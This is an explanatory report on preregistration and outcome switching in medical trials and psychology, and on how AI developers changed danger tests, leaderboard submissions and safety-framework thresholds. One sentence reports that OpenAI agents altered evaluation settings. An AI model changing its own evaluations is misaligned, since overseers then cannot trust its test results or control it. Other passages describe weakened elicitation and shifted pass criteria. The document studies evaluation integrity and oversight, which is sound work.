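The COMPare project examined how often this happens in the top medical journals and how the journals respond when told. The team checked every trial that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of standards for reporting trials. For each trial, the team looked for a protocol from before the trial began. If they found none, they used the last entry from before the start in the registry's archive.

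One researcher compared the plan with the paper, a second checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it. This took one to seven hours per trial. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

The papers reported 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes (76%) as primary. Thirteen trials left out at least one primary outcome. The papers included only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, that were not in the plans and that the authors did not declare as new.

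Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that broke the CONSORT standards, and the team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58.

| Journal | Trials checked | Public protocol from before the trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 3 | 20 | 16 |
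| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 19 | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal* did the most to make changes detectable, since 19 of its 22 trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial began, but it rejected every letter. Its editors said any interested reader could compare the documents. That is true, but the comparison can take up to seven hours per trial.

Editors at *Annals* objected that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor choices and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Plans can be wrong, but CONSORT already allowed for this by asking authors to report any change to the outcomes after the trial began, with reasons. Two journals blamed a lack of space for missing outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of new outcomes that authors had added.

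Comparing a plan with a paper also takes care. One hepatitis C trial had planned to measure the virus four weeks after treatment ended, but the paper instead gave results for the fourth week of the twelve-week treatment. The *New England Journal* told reporters that COMPare had overlooked the planned result in the paper, but its editors had confused the two time points. For another trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and one protocol. Having several plans to choose from makes it easier to find one that matches the paper.

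The letters led to little change. The *BMJ* issued a 149-word correction to one trial, and no journal formally corrected the outcomes of the other 57. *Annals* corrected a statement that a trial's protocol was available on request, after the company behind the trial told the team that the protocol was confidential. It also began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, though it said it had already planned to. The median delay for published letters was 99 days. The team considered continuing beyond the six weeks but decided against it because of the workload and the rejections.

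Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the switches changed any trial's conclusion, and many probably didn't. The COMPare sample is also small for some journals and now eleven years old. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies checked whether switching favoured statistically significant results, and it did in half the trials.

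The team applied its own standard to itself, disclosing in its paper two measurements that were not in its original plan. It also posted its coding of every trial online, which led outsiders to find two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### Did registration reduce the number of positive results?

A registry might also deter changes. If researchers know that anyone can see their planned outcome, they may not try to switch it, and the effect would be fewer positive results rather than more exposed changes.

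The best-known evidence comes from Kaplan and Irvin, who collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

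They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present any of these as the main result, 48% to 56% of the later trials could have claimed success, depending on whether the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome were among the 12. That is close to the earlier 57%, so free choice of outcome could explain nearly the whole drop, though nobody showed that the earlier researchers had chosen their outcomes that way.

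The timing of registration raises a further doubt. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry existed before publication, even if the trial had already begun. According to the start years they list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened in 2000, so it cannot have fixed their outcomes before the researchers started. The registry may still have discouraged later changes, and large government-funded trials probably had a written protocol anyway.

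Much else changed around 2000, so Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the decline. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly moved (60% before, 64% after), so tougher comparison treatments probably don't explain it. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, though, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin conclude that they cannot say registration caused the decline.

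The trials in their list also differ in primary outcome. About 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a bodily measurement, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, but only four of the later ones did. Such measurements are easier to shift than deaths and heart attacks. But this explains little of the drop, because among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, 7 of 14 earlier ones showed a benefit and 1 of 21 later ones did.

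Registration plausibly explains part of this large change. But Kaplan and Irvin did not compare each trial's paper with the history of its registry entry, so their study provides little evidence on whether registration exposes changes. COMPare made that comparison for trials from 2015 and found that outcome switching was common ten years after the journals' rule took effect, so any deterrent effect of registration is incomplete.

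### Psychology studies that departed from their plans

Psychology has no equivalent of the laws that require clinical trials to be registered. Researchers preregister because they believe in it or because a journal rewards it. Some journals, with *Psychological Science* among the first, print a badge on papers that have a preregistered plan.

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked every paper that earned the Preregistered badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 papers had 38 plans, but the researchers had to set aside 11 of them. In four cases it was unclear which document was the final plan, and the other seven plans lacked basic details, such as the statistical analysis or the number of participants.

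For the other 27 studies, two raters compared plan and paper on six points, including the hypothesis, sample size, rules for excluding participants, and analysis. Two studies followed their plans entirely, and one disclosed every departure. The remaining 24 had at least one departure that the paper did not fully disclose, and nine of these disclosed none of their departures. Undisclosed changes were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion rules (12).

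Some departures from the plans were trivial. One team disclosed that it had planned to test 80 children and mistakenly tested 81. Several authors told Claesen and colleagues that they had not mentioned removing duplicate internet addresses because everybody does it. Others had changed their analysis at the request of the journal's reviewers. None of these changes suggests bad intent, but a reader who sees a preregistration badge will tend to assume that the researchers did what they planned.

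These figures probably understate the problem, because the raters coded doubtful cases as no departure. The rule was fair to the researchers, but it rewards vague plans, which are harder to depart from. One remedy is a form with specific questions. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, found that structured forms restricted researchers' later choices better than free-form plans, although neither format eliminated all of those choices.

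Larger samples show similar results. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared the plans and papers of 300 studies and found that undisclosed departures were frequent, with no improvement over time. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023), from the same research project, covers 459 plans. It found that 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, 57% added a new one, and 18% reversed the direction of a prediction. The researchers had expected the added and reversed hypotheses to be statistically significant more often than the others, as they would be if people were hunting for positive results, but did not find sufficient evidence of this. Much of the mismatch may therefore be carelessness or ordinary changes of mind.

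Neighbouring fields do no better. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four manuscripts, 28% of the sample, either followed their plan or disclosed every departure from it. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that more than two-thirds of preregistered studies reported a hypothesis missing from the original plan.

If undisclosed changes are this common, preregistration may do little to curb p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis after seeing the data until the result is statistically significant. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by pairing 193 preregistered studies with 193 unregistered studies on similar topics from the same years. The preregistered studies were no less likely to report positive results, and their effects were no smaller.

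*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, a conference summary, reports that preregistered studies averaged 960 participants, compared with 537 for the others. The uncertainty it gives for the main comparison is wide enough that a moderate effect in either direction can't be ruled out. Researchers who choose to preregister may also differ from those who don't, a weakness that Kaplan and Irvin's design has in another form. The comparison does at least use studies from the same years.

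Almost everything known about these departures comes from specialists who searched for them years after publication. Reviewers were better placed to catch them, since they read the paper before publication and could have opened the plan. But according to Claesen and colleagues, nobody reviewed the plans behind the *Psychological Science* badges. Authors earned a badge by filling out a form with the plan's location, where they could also list any departures.

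Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the study authors for comment, and 19 of 23 replied. The replies led Claesen and colleagues to correct 14 of their 162 codings.

### Reviewing the plan before the data exist

A registered report makes comparing the paper with its plan part of publication. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers criticise the plan while there is still time to improve it. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the researchers carry it out properly. Reviewers can then check the finished paper against a plan they already know. The psychology journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, although Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, point out that parapsychologists had used a prototype long before.

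Registration alone leaves researchers with a motive to depart from their plan, because the journal still decides whether to publish after seeing the result and may prefer a positive one. A registered report removes most of that motive and gives specific people the job of reading the plan.

In a comparison by Scheel and colleagues, which van den Akker and colleagues cite, 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary psychology papers. Some of that gap must come from selection. Researchers may choose the format for questions they are unsure about, where a guarantee of publication is most useful. Still, 96% is implausibly high for honest predictions, especially in a field known for small samples.

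Two earlier comparisons found fewer positive results among preregistered studies than among others (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both included registered reports in the preregistered group. The comparison of 193 pairs excluded registered reports and did not find this difference. This suggests that review before data collection matters more than time-stamping the plan, but the evidence is weak because the comparisons also differed in how they selected hypotheses and matched papers.

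Claesen and colleagues cite a 2018 survey which found that some plans accepted under this format were not publicly available, so only the reviewers could check those papers against their plans.

### A retracted paper about good research practice

Outside critics sometimes check a paper after publication, and in one prominent case the journal acted. A 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* argued that psychology findings replicate well when researchers follow good practice. According to a UC Santa Barbara press release, laboratories at four US universities had discovered and then replicated 16 new findings over six years, using methods that included preregistration and large samples. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' attitudes to preregistration, cited the paper's 86% replication rate as a sign that such practices can drastically increase replication.

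Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer checked what the team had registered and sent the journal a critique. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) reports that this led to an investigation of more than seven months, which ended in a retraction in September 2024. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the journal's reasons. The team had misstated the hypotheses that the project was designed to test and had falsely stated that the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title were preregistered. It had also chosen outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data".

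Some of the best-known advocates of preregistration co-wrote the paper, and the reviewers let the claim through. A reader could easily have been misled by "We preregistered the study", because each experiment in such a project can have a preregistered plan while the pooled analysis behind the headline result does not.

The critics made their case without a whistleblower or access to private files, because the claim of preregistration was specific enough to check and they were persistent. The retraction removes the paper as evidence on whether good practice improves replication, but it doesn't show that good practice fails to do so or that the 16 findings are false.

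### When a change is justified

Many departures from a plan improve the study, so guidance for researchers focuses on how to report them. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* lists common reasons for them, such as unforeseen events, mistakes or missing details in the plan, and assumptions that turn out to be false.

Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, proposes judging each departure from a plan by the validity of the conclusion (whether the analysis suits the data) and the severity of the test (how likely the test was to show the claim wrong if it is wrong). Suppose a plan specifies a statistical test that assumes two groups have equal variance, and the data show that they don't. Switching to a test without that assumption makes the conclusion more valid and reduces severity only slightly, because there is a standard replacement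 and the researchers did not pick it for its result. Dropping six participants because the effect appears without them leaves the test with hardly any severity. A simple count of departures would not distinguish these two changes.

*Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) offers a template for reporting departures from a registered plan. For each one, researchers quote the original plan, describe what they did instead, give the reason, state when they made the change, and explain how it might affect the reader's interpretation. The timing matters most, because a new exclusion rule is fairly harmless if the researchers wrote it before seeing any data but suspicious if they wrote it after a disappointing first analysis. The template relies on researchers to remember the timing and report it honestly, whereas a GLP amendment carries a dated signature.

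Claesen and colleagues suggest running the planned analysis alongside the new one. In one good example from their sample, psychology researchers excluded four participants who had clearly ignored the instructions, under a rule that was not in the plan. They disclosed this and reported that the results were the same with the four included. Readers can then see how much the change affected the results without relying on the researchers' explanation for it.

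Two checklists for clinical trials were updated in 2025. SPIRIT lists what a protocol should contain, including a plan for telling the people concerned about important changes. CONSORT lists what the final report should contain. Its earlier version included changes to outcomes, with reasons. The 2025 version includes important changes to the trial after it began, with reasons, and counts among them any outcomes or analyses that the researchers had not specified in advance. Both checklists also include where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, which should reduce the hours of searching that COMPare needed.

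The wider wording also covers a researcher who keeps the registered outcome but changes the analysis. It doesn't change who does the checking, though. The journals in the COMPare study were already listed as endorsing CONSORT, but when the team pointed out a breach, the *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply.

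## What have AI developers changed in their tests and pass criteria?

AI developers have no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov, so outsiders mostly learn that a test has changed when the developer tells them. Some developers describe the change in detail and give a reason, and in a few cases outsiders found the change themselves. Either way, readers can usually see what a company changed and when, but rarely how its model would have done under the old version of the test.

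### Rewritten laboratory questions

ProtocolQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question describes a published laboratory procedure containing a serious error, reports the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Developers use it in tests for dangerous capabilities because anyone making a biological weapon would need this kind of troubleshooting.

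OpenAI disclosed in its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, a report on the tests and risks of two models released on 16 April 2025, that it had turned 108 of these questions into open-ended ones. It said it did this to make the test harder and more realistic. This is plausible, since a model can eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice test, and people working in a laboratory don't get a list of possible answers.

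A harder test produces lower scores, so it needs a new human comparison. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs take the new version. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below 54%, and only o3 with web browsing and without refusal training scored above 42%.

A reader could therefore tell that OpenAI had changed the test, why, and how the models compared with people on the same questions. The card does not give the date of the rewrite or o3's score on the original questions, so a reader could not tell whether OpenAI already had scores on the original questions when it rewrote them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) use this case as an example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests. They accept that such changes can improve a test, but point out that outsiders can't follow them without good documentation.

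### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of AI models, and a high place in it is good publicity. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had entered many unreleased versions of a model under false names and published the score of only one. They collected about 5,800 contests between models from January to March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous ones. In March, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta was testing 27 variants in the main ranking and another 16 in a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google was testing 10. None of these variants appeared on the public leaderboard.

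To measure the advantage, the team entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which made both models and competes in the ranking.

The paper's simulation is weaker evidence. In one place the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another at about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which runs the ranking, correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how much spread between variants the researchers assumed. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

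LMArena also objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They did, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one. The margins were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average, until new votes corrected it. Meta's variants were presumably not equally good, so part of any gain would have come from finding a better model, which is a legitimate use of testing.

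The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine variants for Cohere in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison quoted LMArena's first reply and was disappointed that it did not address unpublished scores.

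Meta's ranked entry caused a separate dispute. The ranking's operator said that the entry was a version customised to please human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. The operator then added the publicly downloadable version.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several variants, see the scores privately and withdraw an entry partway through. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on variants, for example three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Arena requires neither, so readers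 still can't tell how many attempts preceded a published score.

Doubts have also arisen about which version of a model a developer used for its danger tests. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the data in OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 did not come from the model the company had released. He also found many of the danger test scores too low to take seriously, which would suggest weak elicitation.

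### Late tests and missing techniques

The most specific admissions about elicitation effort come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in September 2023. On 15 October 2024 the company replaced it with a second version and published a review of how well it had followed the first. The log in which Anthropic (2026) records these changes lists four shortfalls:

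- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

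These shortfalls affect a release decision differently. Staff used the three extra days to improve elicitation, which tends to raise the score on a danger test, so the delay can hardly have made the model look safer. Omitting some techniques, however, would have lowered scores. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic judged that using them might have slightly improved performance and that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk, but it gave no figures. Extra answers raised scores on every benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues tried, so the effect may not have been slight.

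Readers learned that some tests were weaker than they should have been, but not which tests, by how much, or for which model. Anthropic had recorded the missing techniques in an internal report. Outsiders could not have found out without the company's own review.

Anthropic argued that its replacement tasks for autonomy were a stronger test of the same ability, but conceded that an ambiguity in the policy could mean it should have updated the policy as well. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the change, a reader who went back to the old policy still found it a bit confusing. GLP would have required an amendment whether or not the new tasks were better.

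The second version also relaxed the rules on effort. It extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. The first version had required staff to spend computing power equal to 1% of a set amount on elicitation, while the second required only that they match the effort expected of potential adversaries. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the short interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, and that specific methods go out of date. A week after the change, on 22 October, the company released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

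Both reasons are plausible, and an adversary may well spend more than 1%. But Anthropic replaced a fixed minimum of effort, which an auditor could check against the computing records, with a requirement to match an adversary's effort, which is a matter of judgement. A failure to meet the new standard would be harder to detect.

OpenAI warns in the o3 card that its results are a lower bound, because more prompting, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more ability. This is true of every such test, so the warning doesn't help a reader tell whether a particular test got less effort than staff had planned.

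Another timing change took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess its models, can now describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that the company can avoid adding recent developments at short notice. The company has also committed in its policy to an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own main procedures.

Changes can come from AI agents as well as staff. OpenAI has reported that some of its own agents altered evaluation settings in July 2026.

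### Anthropic's thresholds

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most of the frameworks define danger in words, so the pass criterion is usually a written description. Only xAI's and Magic's rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, and some laws now require companies to publish those updates.

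Anthropic has the most detailed public history of revisions. The reasons given for its changes come from its own changelog, and the last column is a judgement about whether each change left the company with more or less to do.

| In force from | What changed | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | The ability, at the level first set, did not call for stronger safeguards | Looser |
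| 31 March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | Mixed |
| 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the main dangers | Looser |
| 24 February 2026 | Company's own plans separated from recommendations for the industry | One company pausing alone could make the world less safe | Looser |
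| 2 April 2026 | "Double the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers could take the old wording either way | Harder to trigger |
| 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons reworded | To follow the danger more closely | Unclear |
| 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold not met if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold should catch runaway acceleration | Harder to trigger |

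Not every revision loosened the policy. The revision of 29 April 2026 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's list of versions links to marked-up comparisons for several revisions, but not for the October 2024 and February 2026 rewrites, where readers would most need them.

The May 2025 revision came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. The model was the first to launch under the company's stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. The earlier wording had excused the company from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The new wording excused it from defending against any sophisticated insider, and Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the weapons danger came from many people gaining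 access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the safeguards than from theft. That may well be right, but a reader could not tell whether Anthropic met the old standard when it dropped it.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research changed most often, and it was also the one its models were approaching. Its 2025 framework set the first level at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. On 10 February 2026, shortly after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated that the model did not cross this level, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

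Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole framework. The current threshold requires either models that could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that automation has probably caused. Both are far above entry-level work, but the word "threshold" appears in both versions, so a reader could miss how much it had risen.

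Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic had already promised reports making such a case for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its February statement, so the change to the threshold made little practical difference to reporting. The rewrite weakened the policy more by changing the commitment to pause development. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet and point out that the old version included this commitment. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

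Anthropic had to clarify the new threshold within weeks. The February wording described compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company ruled out that reading. This made the threshold harder to reach, because doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. Anthropic wrote in its online log that the change did not significantly alter the substance of the policy. It wrote the same in the policy's own changelog, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" there.

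The July revision addressed whether AI tools meet the threshold if they only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress from other sources, such as bigger computers, falls by half and AI tools double what remains, overall progress is as fast as before and twice as fast as it would be without the tools. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. This position is coherent, but a company in that situation would owe half its progress to AI.

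The new wording took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. It has a section on how both thresholds were reworded, so readers could see that the criteria had changed since the previous report. METR then reviewed the part on automated research, with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

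Within a week, Anthropic also reached a positive finding, but on different grounds. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

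Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this, because it counts progress that the company observes or expects. But a forecast can't serve as a pass criterion the way 44 tasks out of 100 can, because outsiders can check a score against a number but can only ask whether a forecast was reasonable.

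### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025 and released o3 and o4-mini the next day. In the system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch under the new version. The old version, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The new version kept only the top two levels and three of the areas. It dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its rules on how models behave and how customers use them. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

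OpenAI found that o3 did not reach the High level in any area, but warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would count as High. The old framework also let the company release models rated medium, so the new wording probably did not affect whether o3 could be released. But readers could not tell how o3 would have scored on persuasion under the old framework.

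The new wording sets a fixed baseline year, which makes it harder to shift the criterion unnoticed. As quoted by METR, the High level for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed year, each new model would be compared with the last one, and a long series of small increases might never count as a meaningful one. Anthropic similarly uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for novel weapons.

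Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2025, about two months before the company released Gemini 3 Pro. The criterion in the February 2025 version was whether a model could significantly assist an actor with few resources in using scientific procedures, leading to a substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties. In the wording that METR quotes from version 3.0, the criterion is whether a model helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The new criterion covers more actors but measures harm differently, so it isn't obvious which version is stricter. The company said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that most need close control. The new version also covers harmful manipulation, so the company has one more risk to test for.

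### When a danger test becomes too easy

The most common good reason for replacing a test is saturation, when every model scores near the top and the test can't distinguish between them. This is harmless in a capability benchmark, but in a danger test it means the models have done what the testers feared.

In the o3 card, OpenAI judged that its long questions on making biological weapons were reaching saturation, because the versions of its models without refusal training seemed able to put together information on all five stages of the process. Every model, including the much older GPT-4o, also scored above the human average of 40% on 350 questions about solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI said it was developing additional biology tests that would be harder and closer to real-world risks.

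A harder test may be better, since being able to answer questions is far from being able to make a weapon. But if staff design it after the models have passed the easier test, it can turn a worrying result into a reassuring one. The result also depends on which human score the models are compared with. On a third test, about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, nearly all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but no version of o3 or o4-mini beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. In the biology part of the card, OpenAI does not name a score on any test that would have counted as reaching the High level. Its conclusion therefore did not come from comparing a score with a fixed number, and readers cannot tell what result would have changed it.

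Anthropic gave up fixed tests for a related reason. In October 2024, it wrote that its most accurate tests changed so often that advance board approval was impractical. It also argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. From then on, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. How much this changed is disputed. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, another online discussion, one reader argued that the 2023 policy had never specified any test in full or suggested that the company would design its tests before training a model.

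Saturation justifies adding a harder test, but it doesn't justify removing the old result. OpenAI kept the nearly saturated questions in the o3 card alongside the harder ones, so readers could see that the models did well on the nearly saturated questions but fell short of the experts' consensus on the harder ones. Anthropic had different kinds of reasons for loosening its rules on insiders and elicitation effort. Those reasons may be correct, but each change lowered what the company required of itself within about a week of a release, and Anthropic didn't publish an assessment of the new model against the old rule in either case.

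## Who asks for AI evaluations to be planned in advance, and what must the plan contain?

Several research groups want testers to write a plan before they run an AI evaluation, and AISI writes one for its own tests. The most detailed proposal, PREP-Eval, covers any kind of AI system, including customer-service chatbots. Other proposals cover one kind of test, such as questions about biological weapons. All of this is voluntary. California and the European Union have binding rules, but these apply mainly to changes in a developer's safety framework, so a company can often change a single test without triggering them.

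### PREP-Eval's two registrations

Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases, each with task lists:

1. Goals and objectives: why the team is testing, which version of which system, and how precise the answer has to be.
2. Evaluation design: which methods exist, which one the team chose and why, and how it will analyse the data.
3. Project plan: stages, resources and expected outputs.
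4. Data collection: setup, pilot runs, the full run and data cleaning.
5. Data analysis: a first look at the data, the planned analysis, then checks on its assumptions.
6. Conclusions and review: findings, lessons and next steps.

At step 3.2, the end of the third phase, the team deposits everything written so far in a time-stamped repository or a version control system (software that keeps every past version of a file). It can first remove sensitive or irrelevant details, such as staff names and exact timelines. At step 6.4, the last step, the team writes a final report that explains every departure from the registered plan and deposits it in the repository. Carro and colleagues call these two registrations "the desirable minimum". A team that kept the plan under version control throughout would also record each change as it was made.

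The first registration can be public or private. A private plan might go to a review board or a secure third party, which is the sensible choice for a test about biological weapons. But Carro and colleagues leave open who would receive and manage the registrations, and how to handle trade secrets or hazardous information. A company could store the plan in its own version control system, where no outsider would see it, and still satisfy the wording of step 3.2.

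Lodging a plan publicly also discourages people from running a study first and registering it afterwards, according to Carro and colleagues. Reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, and anyone who already has the results would then have to repeat the study, which in psychology means recruiting new participants. The deterrent is weaker for AI because a team can often rerun a short test overnight.

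The protocol comes with six worked examples, and none shows a plan registered in advance. Five apply the template to existing studies and one is hypothetical. In one of the five, researchers had built a program to find prompts that made GPT-3, an older language model, produce false statements. Carro and colleagues' reconstructed plan includes a target of raising the share of false statements from 30% to above 70%, and the project reached 74%. The researchers had not publicly registered a plan, so a reader can't tell whether anyone chose the 70% target before seeing the result.

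### What a PREP-Eval plan can leave out or change

Step 1.2 calls for success criteria, but these are for judging the quality of the evaluation, such as how wide a margin of error the team will accept, and not the safety of the model. Carro and colleagues say they do not cover in detail how to use results to decide whether to deploy a model. A team could therefore complete every step for a cyber test without writing down the most successes it will allow, such as 44 out of 100. The GLP protocol has the same gap, but there a regulator's reviewers make the final judgement, whereas an AI developer that runs a test usually also decides what the score means.

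The team can still change the plan after registering it. Pilot runs come after registration, at step 4.1, and the team may revise its instructions, tools or design in response, provided it records all changes. At step 5.1, after a first look at the results, it may revise the analysis and set rules for leaving out data points or whole tasks, again with a written reason. A tester who dropped seven cyber tasks because their software was broken would be following the protocol, but a tester who checked for faults only in the seven tasks the model had solved could also appear to follow it.

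GLP would require the study director to sign and date each intended change. PREP-Eval's task lists call for a record and a reason, but not a date or signature, and they don't distinguish intended changes from accidental departures. Selected outsiders may compare the result with the plan, but nobody has to. A team could write all its explanations at step 6.4, when it already knows the result.

Carro and colleagues answer two common objections to this kind of planning. The first is that it takes too much work up front. They reply that a team without a plan may discover too late that it has too little data or no task that measures an important ability. The second is that plans prevent exploration. They reply that departures are "completely acceptable" if the team explains them clearly.

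They also admit that the protocol fits some tests poorly, including those on very short timelines and routine tests with settled methods. It is most useful to small and medium-sized teams and is unlikely to cover everything a large developer does for a new model. The exception for short timelines is important because tests for dangerous abilities often happen in the last weeks before a release. McCaslin and colleagues note that such tests often involve many teams under intense time pressure.

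### Borrowed from data mining and psychology

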